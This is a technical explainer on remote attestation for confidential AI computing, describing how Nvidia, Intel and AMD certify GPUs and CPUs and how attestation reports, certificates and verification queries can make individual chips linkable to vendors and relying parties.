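# Vendor-run attestation services and the linkability of chips

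## What is remote attestation, and when is a device linkable?

Remote attestation lets a device prove to a distant party what hardware it is and what firmware or software it runs. The device signs a report about itself with a key that its manufacturer has vouched for, and the distant party checks the signature. For AI chips, attestation matters mostly for confidential computing, which runs a workload in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation proves that this protection is switched on. But a signature that proves a chip is genuine can also reveal which chip it is, and the company that designed the chip often runs the service that checks the signature. Anyone who sees many such reports may be able to track individual chips from one job to the next.

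An AI company that runs its model on a rented GPU has to load the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, into the memory of a machine it does not own. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk a model provider faces. Providers can avoid this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and selling access, but NVIDIA says customers then lose control over where their data goes. NVIDIA extended the rented option on 21 October 2026 by launching Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models use dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

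The AI company ships the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for releasing it. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine (one whose memory the hardware protects) from an image the AI company built and signed, and assigns it a GPU. A checking service sends a fresh random number. Software inside the virtual machine collects reports from the CPU and GPU and measurements of the virtual machine, all tied to that number. The service compares them with a list of approved values. If everything matches, a key broker sends the key over a secure channel into the protected memory, and the model starts. If the firmware is not approved or a security feature is off, the broker does not send the key, and the operator cannot decrypt the weights.

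### Who plays which part

The standard vocabulary for this exchange comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a set of roles, and one company can hold several at once. Five of these roles matter here.

| Role | What it does | In the rented-GPU case |
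|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report, called evidence | The confidential virtual machine with its CPU and GPU |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A service of the chip vendor, or software that the AI company runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The AI company's key broker |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can sign honest evidence | Nvidia for the GPU, Intel or AMD for the CPU |
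| Reference-value provider | Publishes the measurements of genuine firmware | Nvidia for the GPU's firmware, the AI company for its own virtual-machine image |

The endorser is nearly always the vendor, because the vendor controls the factory where the chip gets its keys. The vendor also supplies the reference values, because it knows what its firmware should look like. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company fills both roles for its networking products. The verifier's role is less tied to the vendor. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a choice for customers between a cloud service that NVIDIA runs and a verifier they run themselves.

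Who sees the evidence depends on where the verifier sits. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two models. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the relying party, as a citizen shows a passport at a border without bringing a birth certificate. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it on to a verifier and waits for an answer.

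The AI company Cohere sells a hosted model service that uses both, as its *Remote Attestation* explains. On servers with Intel CPUs, a service called Intel Trust Authority examines the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes, and the customer's software checks only the token. On servers with AMD CPUs, the customer's software receives the raw evidence and examines the CPU's part itself, so the customer is both verifier and relying party. The software still relies on Nvidia's remote service to examine the GPU's part.

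### What the verifier checks

A digital signature scheme gives its user a private key *sk*, which stays secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. Signing a message *m* produces a short string σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which is either true or false. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly make a σ that passes, and changing a single character of *m* makes the check fail. In attestation, *m* holds the random number and the measurements, and *sk* is the attestation key inside the chip.

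A passing check shows that the holder of *sk* signed, but not that *sk* is in a real GPU rather than in a script on a laptop. To establish that, the verifier needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Vendors issue certificates in chains. A root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the next key down, and the last certificate is the device certificate for the key in one particular chip. The verifier checks each signature up the chain until it reaches a root key that it stored in advance, so it needs only one stored key to check every chip the vendor has made.

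Attestation would be worthless if software on the machine could copy the private key, so the key has to come from something that software cannot access or change, called the hardware root of trust. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes its usual form as a secret that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, from which the chip derives its signing keys.

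The root of trust also takes the first measurement. A measurement is typically a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of code. The same code always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different code that gives it too. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before the bootloader runs, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so someone outside the device, the endorser, has to vouch for it.

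A signed list of good measurements could still be out of date. An operator might record a valid report on Monday, load altered firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. The fresh random number, called a nonce, prevents this because the verifier picks a new one for every check. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* has users generate a 32-byte nonce, which allows 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for anyone to collect signed answers in advance. A signature over the nonce must be newer than the nonce, but the measurements it covers may be older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device can take measurements at start-up and sign them much later, and they leave it to the signer to make sure that the values still hold.

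Finally, if a key leaks or a firmware release turns out to have a vulnerability, the issuer must revoke a certificate that still looks valid. Verifiers usually find out in one of two ways. The issuer can publish a signed list of the serial numbers of all revoked certificates, which the verifier downloads periodically and searches locally. Or the issuer can run a server that verifiers query about one certificate at a time, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which Nvidia's revocation service uses.

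The online query gives a more current answer than the downloaded list, but the issuer also learns which certificate somebody is checking, when, and from which network address. A download of the whole list reveals only that somebody wanted it. A query about a device certificate reveals more than a query about a certificate that signs reference values, because the device certificate covers one chip, while the other covers every chip with that firmware.

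### Four words for how much an observer knows

Engineers take most of their privacy vocabulary from work on people. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig et al., 2013) defines the terms for human beings, and the definitions apply to chips with little change. Chips have no privacy of their own, but the companies that own and rent them have information to protect, such as the size of a fleet or the days on which a customer was busy. Each term applies relative to a particular observer, so a report can be anonymous to a customer even though the vendor can tell which chip produced it.

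In a rental company's fleet of 5,000 GPUs of one model, a chip is identifiable to an observer who can work out which physical unit it is, for example by matching a serial number in the report to delivery records. Two attestations are linkable when the observer can tell that the same chip made both. For example, someone who finds that the same public key verifies a report from March and another from April has linked them, even without knowing where the chip is or who owns it. A chip is pseudonymous when it is known by a made-up name that has meaning in only one setting. A customer's logs might list "GPU 7f3a" for job after job, for instance, while nobody can match that label to a serial number. A chip is anonymous when the observer learns that one of the 5,000 signed but cannot tell which.

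Those 5,000 GPUs are the anonymity set, the chips that the observer cannot rule out as the signer. A smaller set gives less anonymity, and the set shrinks easily. If the evidence includes a firmware version that only 40 of the 5,000 GPUs run, the set shrinks to 40. If only one GPU runs that version, the observer can identify the chip without a serial number.

Linking makes this worse. Suppose the March report narrows the signer down to those 40, and the April report narrows it down to 500 GPUs in one building. Neither report reveals much alone, but an observer who knows that the same chip signed both can intersect the two groups, which may leave only three or four candidates. And once anything, such as a support ticket, ties one linked report to a serial number, every other report in the series is tied to that number too.

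### Two ways to link the same chip

One source of linkability is the signature in the evidence, which remains even if the serial number is deleted from the report. An ordinary signature can only be checked with the matching public key, so if the vendor has given every chip its own key pair, the public key identifies the chip just as a serial number would. Giving thousands of chips the same key would hide which one signed, but an attacker who extracted that key could imitate all of them, and revoking it would disqualify the whole group. The alternative is a different kind of signature, such as direct anonymous attestation, which Birkholz and colleagues mention. It shows the verifier only that the attester belongs to a large set.

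The second source is the traffic that checking creates. A verifier may send evidence to the vendor's service, fetch reference values for a certain firmware version, or ask about the status of a certificate. Each request comes from a network address at a particular time. Even when the messages are encrypted, an observer can draw conclusions from their timing, size and frequency, which Cooper and colleagues call traffic analysis. A vendor that runs the service can also read the contents.

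Reports can be linked through their signatures or through the requests that carry them to the vendor, and preventing one does not prevent the other. Suppose a customer has a single GPU that signs anonymously and sends its evidence to the vendor every hour from the same address. The signatures show only that the GPU is one of many, but the vendor can link the requests without looking at the signatures. If a customer instead verifies everything locally, with downloaded lists and reference values, the vendor sees almost nothing. But if each chip has its own key, the customer and anyone who receives the evidence from them can still link every report from the same chip.

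### Whether the verifier needs to know which chip it is

Attestation of a workload does not in itself require knowing which chip ran it. Cohere says its attestation checks whether the hardware is genuine, whether its configuration is secure, and whether it runs the expected code. None of these checks is about which chip is responding. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, which covers measurements of whole systems, includes only values that stay the same from one machine to another, so the comparison gives the same result on any of them. Birkholz and colleagues note more generally that a verifier's policy can be specific to a manufacturer without being specific to a device. In the rented-GPU case, the key broker needs to confirm only that the weights are going to a genuine, correctly configured GPU.

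Some relying parties want more than that. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. They add that a person with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways that a remote party cannot. This matters for rented GPUs because NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the things its design does not protect against. An AI company could sensibly refuse to send its weights to any GPU outside a few buildings it trusts.

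Birkholz and colleagues suggest that an owner can act as endorser for its own devices and vouch only for those. A verifier could then learn that a GPU belongs to a group, such as the devices in an approved data centre, without learning which rack it sits in. Revocation is harder to reconcile with anonymity. If an attacker has extracted the key from a chip, verifiers can refuse that key's signatures only if they have some way to recognise them.

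## How is an Nvidia GPU verified?

Nvidia gives every GPU its own key and certificate, so it can revoke one compromised chip without affecting the rest. The drawback is that every report comes with a certificate unique to one GPU. Nvidia also runs three online services for checking reports. A customer can do most of the checking on its own machines, but in the usual setup its software still contacts Nvidia to check each chip's certificate.

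Nvidia has published some of its attestation software, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs the attestation process on an H100, which belongs to Hopper, the first GPU generation for which Nvidia offered confidential computing. The researchers intercepted calls between Nvidia's driver, its attestation tools and the chip, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's white papers and patents.

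### From the fused key to the signed report

The factory burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses inside each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that only a small security processor can use the key. Nvidia said in a talk that a different processor handles attestation, but the researchers think this makes no difference to security, because both processors are in the part of the chip assumed to be secure.

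The GPU uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. To make the attestation key, the GPU combines its fused secret *s* with a hash *h* of its firmware. In outline, it computes a seed *f*(*s*, *h*) with a one-way function *f* and generates the key pair from that seed. Altered firmware has a different hash, which leads to an unrelated key pair, so it cannot sign with the approved version's key.

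A firmware update can give a GPU a new attestation key, but the GPU's device identity certificate stays the same. Anyone who has the whole certificate chain can still link reports from before and after the update.

An attestation begins when software in the confidential virtual machine asks the GPU for its measurements and passes on the verifier's 32-byte nonce. The GPU replies with an attestation report, which is the standard measurement response of the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that devices use to identify themselves to the computer they are plugged into. Gu and colleagues found that the report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the on-card firmware that starts the GPU. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.

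### The five certificates

The verifier checks that signature with a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. Gu and colleagues extracted the chain from their test machine.

| Certificate | Key it vouches for | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's attestation key | The GPU, with its device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's device identity key | Nvidia's provisioner authority | The GPU |
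| Provisioner | The provisioner authority's key | Nvidia's authority for that GPU model | The driver |
| Model | The model authority's key | Nvidia's root authority | The driver |
| Root | The root authority's key | The root authority itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The substitution in the last row protects against a compromised driver. Without it, an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false root certificate and build a false chain on it. Nvidia's tool also fails the GPU if the chain doesn't contain exactly five certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

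The certificates for individual GPUs appear to have no practical expiry date. Intel (2026), whose attestation service also handles Nvidia GPUs, published a sample result in which the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999. The certificates for the reference values in the same sample expire in 2027. If the sample is typical, Nvidia can withdraw its endorsement of a chip only by revoking a certificate, and a verifier that skips the revocation check would accept a compromised GPU indefinitely.

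### Nvidia's three services

The first service, called the RIM service, supplies reference values in signed files that Nvidia publishes, known as reference integrity manifests (RIMs). An IETF wiki page on the service shows that anyone can list and download the files. A typical request includes the identifier NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, which names a driver version for the Hopper chip family and contains nothing about a particular GPU. The service also has manifests for Nvidia's network cards and switches.

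A verifier needs two manifests for each GPU, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It reads both version numbers from the report, fetches the matching manifests, and checks Nvidia's signature on each through a separate certificate chain. It then compares the GPU's records with the values allowed in the manifests. Nvidia treats it as a failure if both manifests set a value for the same record. If every comparison succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to the READY state and start work, as Gu and colleagues describe.

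The second service answers OCSP queries about whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain or in the chains behind the manifests. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, it recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement. If it has revoked the certificate behind a manifest, the user can keep the GPU but has to move to another version of the driver or VBIOS.

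The third service is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the whole check for the customer. According to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, the customer's software sends NRAS the nonce, the GPU's architecture, and the evidence and certificates for each GPU. NRAS checks the certificates and the signature on the report, queries the other two services, and returns a signed token with the result.

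Nvidia explains that NRAS itself runs in an enclave, a protected environment that can attest to its own code. One of the service's error messages mentions a missing "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests that the enclave is Amazon's Nitro product. The enclave is meant to stop outsiders from tampering with the check, but Nvidia can still identify the chips. Its privacy notice for NRAS says that it collects certificates that uniquely identify them.

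### What the token contains

NVIDIA explains that NRAS returns one overall token for the request and a separate token for each device, in a format called the Entity Attestation Token. The overall token contains a hash of each device's results, so swapping one GPU's results for another's would break the match. Each fact in a token is called a claim. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU in the latest version, most of them about whether one step of the check succeeded. The table shows the claims that reveal the most about the GPU.

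| Claim | What it reports | What it reveals about which chip this is |
|---|---|---|
| measres | Whether the measurements match the reference values | Nothing |
| secboot and dbgstat | Whether secure boot is on and debugging is off | Very little |
| Certificate status | Whether the GPU's chain is valid and unrevoked | Nothing |
| hwmodel | The hardware model, such as GB100 | The model |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | The software and firmware in use | The group of GPUs with the same versions |
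| ueid | The "Universal Entity Id" | The individual GPU |

The token therefore identifies the device. Intel's sample includes two GPUs of the same model, with the same driver and VBIOS, attested in the same request with the same nonce. Nearly all of their claims match, but each GPU has its own 48-digit ueid. A relying party that stores these tokens can link two jobs on the same GPU by comparing ueids, without handling the certificates.

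Version 1.0 of the token included two identifiers unique to the GPU, the ueid and the UUID. Nvidia dropped the UUID from version 2.0 onwards but kept the ueid. Version 3.0 also has an optional list of the links between the GPU and the switches that connect it to other GPUs. Nvidia describes these links as unique, so the list might help an observer work out which GPUs are in the same machine.

The overall token discloses less. Its claims are the version, issuer, subject, nonce, pass or fail result and hashes of the device results. A key broker that received only this token could confirm that every GPU had passed, but it would not receive the GPU's ueid, model or driver version, so it could not enforce its own minimum driver version.

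### What a local verifier still asks Nvidia

Customers can also run a verifier themselves, which performs the same checks as NRAS but keeps the evidence on their own machines. Nvidia ranks this option lower in the title of its page *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The page attributes the higher security of NRAS to Nvidia's cloud services but does not explain what a local check would miss.

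One difference between the local verifier and NRAS is where the check happens. In the setup that Gu and colleagues describe, the local verifier runs inside the confidential virtual machine that uses the GPU. An AI company that relies on its result remotely must first confirm that nobody has altered the verifier, which it can do using the CPU's attestation of the virtual machine. With NRAS, the company relies on Nvidia's signature instead. A customer that sends the evidence to a verifier on its own premises avoids both dependencies but has to operate another server.

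A local verifier is only partly independent of Nvidia. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* states that it still uses the RIM and OCSP services. In NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0* of nvtrust, the company's open-source attestation tools, the local mode omits the address of NRAS but takes one for each of the other two services. Both addresses are Nvidia's unless the customer changes them. In the newer toolkit, the function that creates a local verifier likewise takes a store of manifests and an OCSP client, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification*.

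The request for a manifest reveals to Nvidia which driver or VBIOS version somebody is using. The OCSP query is more specific because, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, it contains a certificate's serial number and hashes of the issuer's name and key. The example there is a query about a certificate for reference values, which many GPUs share. But the page describes the service as one for checking device identity certificates, and Gu and colleagues report that the verifier checks the status of each certificate from the device identity certificate upwards.

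Together, these sources show that a local verifier in its standard setup sends Nvidia the serial number of a certificate that belongs to one GPU. This differs from the serial number on the GPU's label, but Nvidia issued the certificate, so it is well placed to know which chip has it. The checks do not cover the attestation certificate, which the GPU itself signs.

Nvidia's GPU verifiers use online OCSP queries, but Nvidia could in principle publish a downloadable list of revoked GPU certificates instead. It has such a list for at least one other product, the ConnectX-7 network card. The IETF page shows that the certificate behind the card's reference values contains addresses for both a downloadable list and OCSP queries.

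### What customers can store or run offline

Reference values are easy to store because every GPU with the same driver or VBIOS version uses the same manifest. The local verifier can read both the driver and VBIOS manifests from disk, according to Nvidia's list of the verifier's options. A customer with 5,000 identical GPUs could download the two manifests once and reuse them until the next update, and Nvidia would learn only that someone had downloaded the manifests for those versions.

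Certificate status is harder to store because it goes out of date. An example response in Nvidia's documentation is valid for 24 hours. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps each response until the customer's time limit or the response's next update time, whichever comes first. Suppose a server with eight GPUs attests every hour. Without a cache, the verifier would query Nvidia about a device identity certificate 8 × 24 = 192 times a day. If responses about GPUs also last 24 hours, a cache would reduce that to eight. Nvidia could no longer tell how often each GPU attests, but it would still receive a query about every GPU once a day.

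A customer can also put its own cache between its verifiers and Nvidia. According to Nvidia, version 2.3.0 of nvtrust made this easier by letting customers enter their own addresses for both services and turn off the nonce in OCSP queries. Turning off the nonce helps because a stored answer cannot contain a nonce that the verifier has only just chosen. Nvidia signs its answers, so the operator of a cache cannot change "revoked" to "good". However, the operator can keep serving an old "good" until it expires, even if Nvidia has since revoked the certificate.

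Nvidia offers Trust Outpost for sites with no internet connection. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises system that stores RIM and OCSP data, suited to isolated networks and to organisations with strict rules about where data may go. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a design for confidential AI systems, allows a local cache in place of a connection to Nvidia, but it lists expired data among the faults that testers should try out on the system. Somebody therefore still has to bring fresh data from Nvidia into the isolated site.

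### Checking the CPU and GPU together

A GPU's report alone does not show that a workload is safe. The weights pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and software in the virtual machine controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. A key broker therefore needs evidence about both the GPU and the CPU that runs the virtual machine.

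Intel and Nvidia have built a joint procedure for verifying a CPU and GPU together. A client program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the Intel CPU's protected environment and from the GPU's driver, and sends both sets to Intel Trust Authority. Intel's service examines the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. NRAS returns a token, and Intel's service checks Nvidia's certificate on it. Intel's service then issues its own token, which includes Nvidia's results, so the key broker receives a single token covering both chips. Intel also offers a check of the GPU alone, but says this is not a complete solution for confidential computing.

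The combined result depends on both companies' services. If NRAS is down or too slow, Intel's service issues no token, even when the CPU has passed. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that customers program their software to retry. Customers can include a key for their NRAS account, which Intel passes on to Nvidia. If they don't, Nvidia does not guarantee availability and may limit the number of requests.

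One request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in a typical AI server. The answer contains a single pass or fail result for the whole group and separate details for each GPU. Whoever handles a batched request learns which GPUs a customer is using together. In the combined procedure, both Intel and Nvidia receive that information.

Intel's service can use a local GPU verifier instead of making a live call to NRAS, but Intel notes that the local verifier still gets its manifests and certificate status from Nvidia. Trustee, an open-source program that checks evidence and releases secrets, also sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default, according to Nvidia. A customer that installs independent software may therefore still rely on Nvidia to run the check.

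### Which chips Nvidia and others support

According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, NRAS launched in July 2023 with support for the H100, a Hopper GPU, and added the next generation, Blackwell, in January 2025. Intel lists the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell GPU, as the models it and its customers have validated. Intel's client software also accepts the H200 and the B100. In the C version of that software, one unsupported GPU causes an error for the whole server.

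Some details may differ on newer chips. Gu and colleagues tested one H100 at a time, because their system did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs. They also saw signs in the driver that Nvidia had moved some start-up functions to another processor in Blackwell. Their account of the certificates is therefore most reliable for Hopper, the H100's generation. Intel's sample shows that Blackwell GPUs still go through the same kinds of certificate and manifest checks, and that each has its own ueid.

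A device can have more than one endorser, as Nvidia's own networking products show. According to Nvidia, the BlueField-3, a processor that handles network traffic for a server, stores Nvidia's certificate chain in one slot and has further slots for chains that the customer supplies. A data-centre owner could use those slots to vouch for its own devices. Nvidia's GPU documentation, however, describes only the chain that ends at Nvidia's root.

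Other companies' AI chips offer less to compare. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's system as the first commercial one for GPUs. They also mention confidential computing research on other accelerators, including intelligence processing units (IPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), where researchers generally have more freedom to customise the hardware. Academics who designed earlier systems for GPUs lacked that freedom. The team behind one of them, Graviton, proposed changes to the GPU's command processor but could evaluate them only in emulation, because Nvidia's hardware is proprietary.

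## How do Intel and AMD vouch for their CPUs?

Intel and AMD certify keys that normally belong to one CPU or one server, so a relying party can link their reports as easily as Nvidia's. Intel and AMD can learn less than Nvidia about day-to-day use, because an operator can download a server's certificate once and reuse it, and verifiers can check it against revocation lists that are the same for everybody. AMD also offers cloud providers a key that many of their CPUs share. This key can hide the individual chip from the provider's customers, but AMD still receives each chip's ID when the provider installs the key.

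### How a CPU gets a certificate from Intel

Intel's current attestation system is called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). It is the only remote attestation Intel supports for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects parts of a program in memory regions called enclaves. Intel also uses DCAP for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects whole virtual machines, the kind of protection a rented GPU requires. Intel's first attestation service used an anonymous scheme called EPID, according to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018).

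With DCAP, customers can check evidence without sending it to Intel. Intel says some customers are reluctant to outsource trust decisions, and that widely distributed applications such as peer-to-peer networks benefit from having no single point of verification.

Each CPU has a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a unique 16-byte number. In a server with several CPUs, one PPID covers the whole machine. Intel (2020) specifies that the PPID does not depend on the firmware version. The server also has a signing key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which changes when an update raises a security version. Only an enclave that Intel has signed can use the PCK.

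Intel can certify the PCK of a single-CPU server without receiving a key from it. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the documentation for a data-analysis product, explains that the CPU derives its PCK from a root key, and that Intel keeps a copy of every CPU's root key for this purpose. Intel requires the operator to identify the CPU by its PPID, encrypted with a 3,072-bit RSA key, and to send three values that describe the security versions and the certification software. Intel then returns the certificate.

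The encryption hides the PPID from software that relays the request, but only until the reply arrives. Every PCK certificate must contain the PPID unencrypted, so anyone who receives the certificate can read it. The certificate also lists the security versions of 16 components and a code for the CPU's family and model. It is valid for about seven years.

Intel learns from the request that a particular CPU is in use, how up to date it is, and which network address the request came from. The operator can add a subscription key, which ties the request to a customer account, but Intel does not require one.

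### Why servers with several CPUs have to register

In a server with more than one CPU, the CPUs have to share keys so that SGX can treat them as one machine. The CPUs generate these platform keys when the server is assembled (Intel, 2021). Intel has no copy because the keys did not exist when the CPUs left the factory, so the server has to register with Intel before it can attest.

Microcode, the low-level code inside the CPUs, prepares a file called the platform manifest. It contains information about every CPU in the server, a signature from each one, and the platform keys, encrypted for Intel's registration service. The service looks up each CPU in its database and checks that the CPU is genuine and that Intel has not revoked it. Intel can then certify a PCK derived from the platform keys.

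Operators can register in two ways, which differ in what Intel keeps:

- **Direct registration.** The operator sends the manifest to the registration service, and Intel stores the platform keys. The operator can then request certificates with the PPID alone.
- **Indirect registration.** The operator sends the manifest along with its request for a certificate. Intel derives the PCK, discards the platform keys immediately, and keeps what it calls "the standard platform metadata".

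The first method an operator uses fixes the policy for that server. A flag in the PCK certificate shows relying parties whether Intel has stored the keys. After some security updates, the operator has to send Intel an updated manifest before getting a new certificate.

Either way, Intel learns which CPUs are in the same server, something it would not learn from certificate requests for single-CPU machines. Intel also learns when an operator later adds a CPU to a registered server, because its service has to issue a membership certificate for the new CPU. That request does require a subscription key.

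### What a relying party finds in the quote

Intel calls its signed evidence a quote. Intel (2025) describes how an SGX server produces one:

1. The enclave that wants to prove itself gets a report of its measurements from the CPU. It can include data of its own, such as the verifier's nonce.
2. An Intel-signed program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it with an attestation key that it has generated.
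3. A second Intel-signed enclave uses the PCK to vouch for the attestation key. It signs a statement that contains a hash of that key, and it can do this before anyone asks for a quote.
4. The finished quote contains the report, both signatures, the public attestation key and the PCK certificate chain.

The verifier follows the chain from Intel's root certificate to an intermediate certificate, the PCK certificate, the attestation key and the measurements. It then compares the server's security versions with data that Intel publishes. A quote with valid signatures can still get the result "out of date", in which case the relying party has to decide whether to accept it. The customer can run Intel's verification software on an ordinary computer. If the software runs inside an Intel-signed enclave instead, other parties can check that nobody has tampered with the result.

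A relying party has several ways to recognise the server. The certificate contains the PPID and, if the server has several CPUs, a second 16-byte number, the platform instance ID. The public PCK is the same in every quote until an update changes it. The quote's header also contains a 16-byte identifier for the quoting enclave. This identifier is the same in every quote from that enclave on that server, so it links the quotes, although Intel notes that it is not a hardware identifier because the enclave generates it.

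Intel's verification software extracts the PPID and passes it to the relying party, and Intel suggests using it for "platform ownership checks". For example, a company could keep a list of its own servers' PPIDs and refuse to send secrets to any other machine. The quote format also has an optional field where a quoting enclave can add details such as the customer, geography or network.

### How caching keeps Intel out of later checks

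The PCK certificate changes only when the machine's security version does, so the operator can store it. Intel (2023) provides a design for a caching server that stores these certificates for a whole data centre. When the operator installs a machine, a tool collects its encrypted PPID, version numbers and quoting-enclave identifier. The caching server uses the PPID and version numbers to download the PCK certificates from Intel, and also downloads revocation lists and the data on security versions. Intel can send the certificates for all of a machine's security levels at once, so some updates need no new request.

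When a server later produces a quote, it requests its certificate from the cache, using the quoting-enclave identifier to identify itself. The verifier can get the revocation lists and version data from the same cache. If an operator has 1,000 single-CPU servers and each attests once an hour, they produce 24,000 quotes a day. Intel received one certificate request for each server at installation, but it receives none of the quotes, so it does not learn when a server attests, what software the server runs, or who relies on the result.

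Some requests to Intel continue because the revocation lists and version data go out of date, but these requests are not about individual servers. Intel has separate intermediate authorities for single-CPU and multi-CPU servers, and each publishes one revocation list for all its PCK certificates. The version data covers every CPU with the same family and model code. Nvidia's local verifier, by contrast, normally sends a request about the certificate of one particular GPU.

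In "LAZY" mode, the caching server contacts Intel whenever a server requests data that the cache lacks, so a new server's first attestation may trigger a request to Intel that includes its encrypted PPID. In the other modes, the cache returns an error when data is missing. For isolated networks, Intel's collection tool can write the identifiers to a file, and an administrator can load the data into the cache by hand.

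Customers lose this privacy if they use Intel Trust Authority, which receives the evidence itself, including the PPID in the certificate.

### How AMD identifies a chip

AMD's equivalent of TDX is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), which protects whole virtual machines. AMD introduced it in 2021 with the third generation of its EPYC server CPUs, according to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022). A security processor inside the chip signs the attestation reports. The virtual machine requests a report with an encrypted message, in which it can include 64 bytes of its own data, such as a nonce. The operator's software carries the message but cannot read it, or change it without detection.

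The signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) explains that the chip uses a key derivation function to compute it from a secret unique to the chip and the security versions of its firmware. The chip can compute the key for its current versions or older ones, but not for newer ones. A signature with the key for version 5 therefore shows that the chip's firmware is at least version 5.

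After an update, an AMD CPU needs a new certificate from AMD, whereas an Nvidia GPU itself signs the certificate for its new attestation key.

The report contains a chip ID, which the verifier uses to find the certificate that matches the signature. The ID is 64 bytes long on AMD's Milan and Genoa EPYC generations and an 8-byte random number on the later Turin generation. The certificate also contains this number, labeled "hardware ID".

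### What AMD's certificate service learns

AMD issues VCEK certificates through an online service, the Key Distribution Service (KDS). AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) specifies that the web address for a request contains the product name, the hardware ID and the firmware's security versions. The hardware ID is 128 characters long in an IETF wiki page's example for a Milan CPU. AMD can read the ID, but outsiders on the network cannot because the connection is encrypted.

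The example request contains no password or account key, so anyone who knows a chip's hardware ID can apparently get its certificate. The service offers no way to list the chips that exist. AMD generates each certificate on request and does not store it. The start date is one day before the request, to allow for clocks that are slightly wrong. In the IETF example, a certificate requested on 16 April 2025 is valid from 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2032. A relying party can therefore tell from the start date when somebody downloaded the certificate.

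What AMD learns depends on who makes the request. Powell describes a setup in which the operator's host machine downloads and stores the certificate chain. The virtual machine receives the chain with its report and can pass both to the relying party. AMD then sees one request from the operator for each chip and firmware version, and learns nothing about later attestations.

But a relying party can also take the chip ID from the report and request the certificate directly from AMD. If customers of the 1,000-server operator did this for every hourly report, AMD would receive 24,000 requests a day, each containing a hardware ID and coming from the network address of whoever was checking the chip. AMD may limit requests, typically when identical ones arrive within ten seconds of each other, but that would not stop hourly downloads.

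Operators can also fetch certificates before an update. An AMD document says a request can name security versions higher than those of any released firmware, so that a certificate is ready when the firmware arrives. The same document also lists requesting a version above the latest as an error, so it is unclear how far ahead an operator can request certificates. Alternatively, the operator can install new firmware and have the chip keep signing with the key for the old version until customers have the new certificate.

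AMD publishes one downloadable revocation list for each product, so consulting it does not reveal which chip is being checked. AMD may also be unable to use the list to revoke a single chip, because such lists identify certificates by serial number and every VCEK certificate has serial number zero.

### What happens when an operator masks the chip ID

The operator controls two masking settings in AMD's firmware. The first, MASK_CHIP_ID, replaces the chip ID in every report with zeros. The second, MASK_CHIP_KEY, stops the firmware from signing reports and fills the signature field with zeros. A relying party cannot verify an unsigned report, so only the first setting is compatible with remote attestation.

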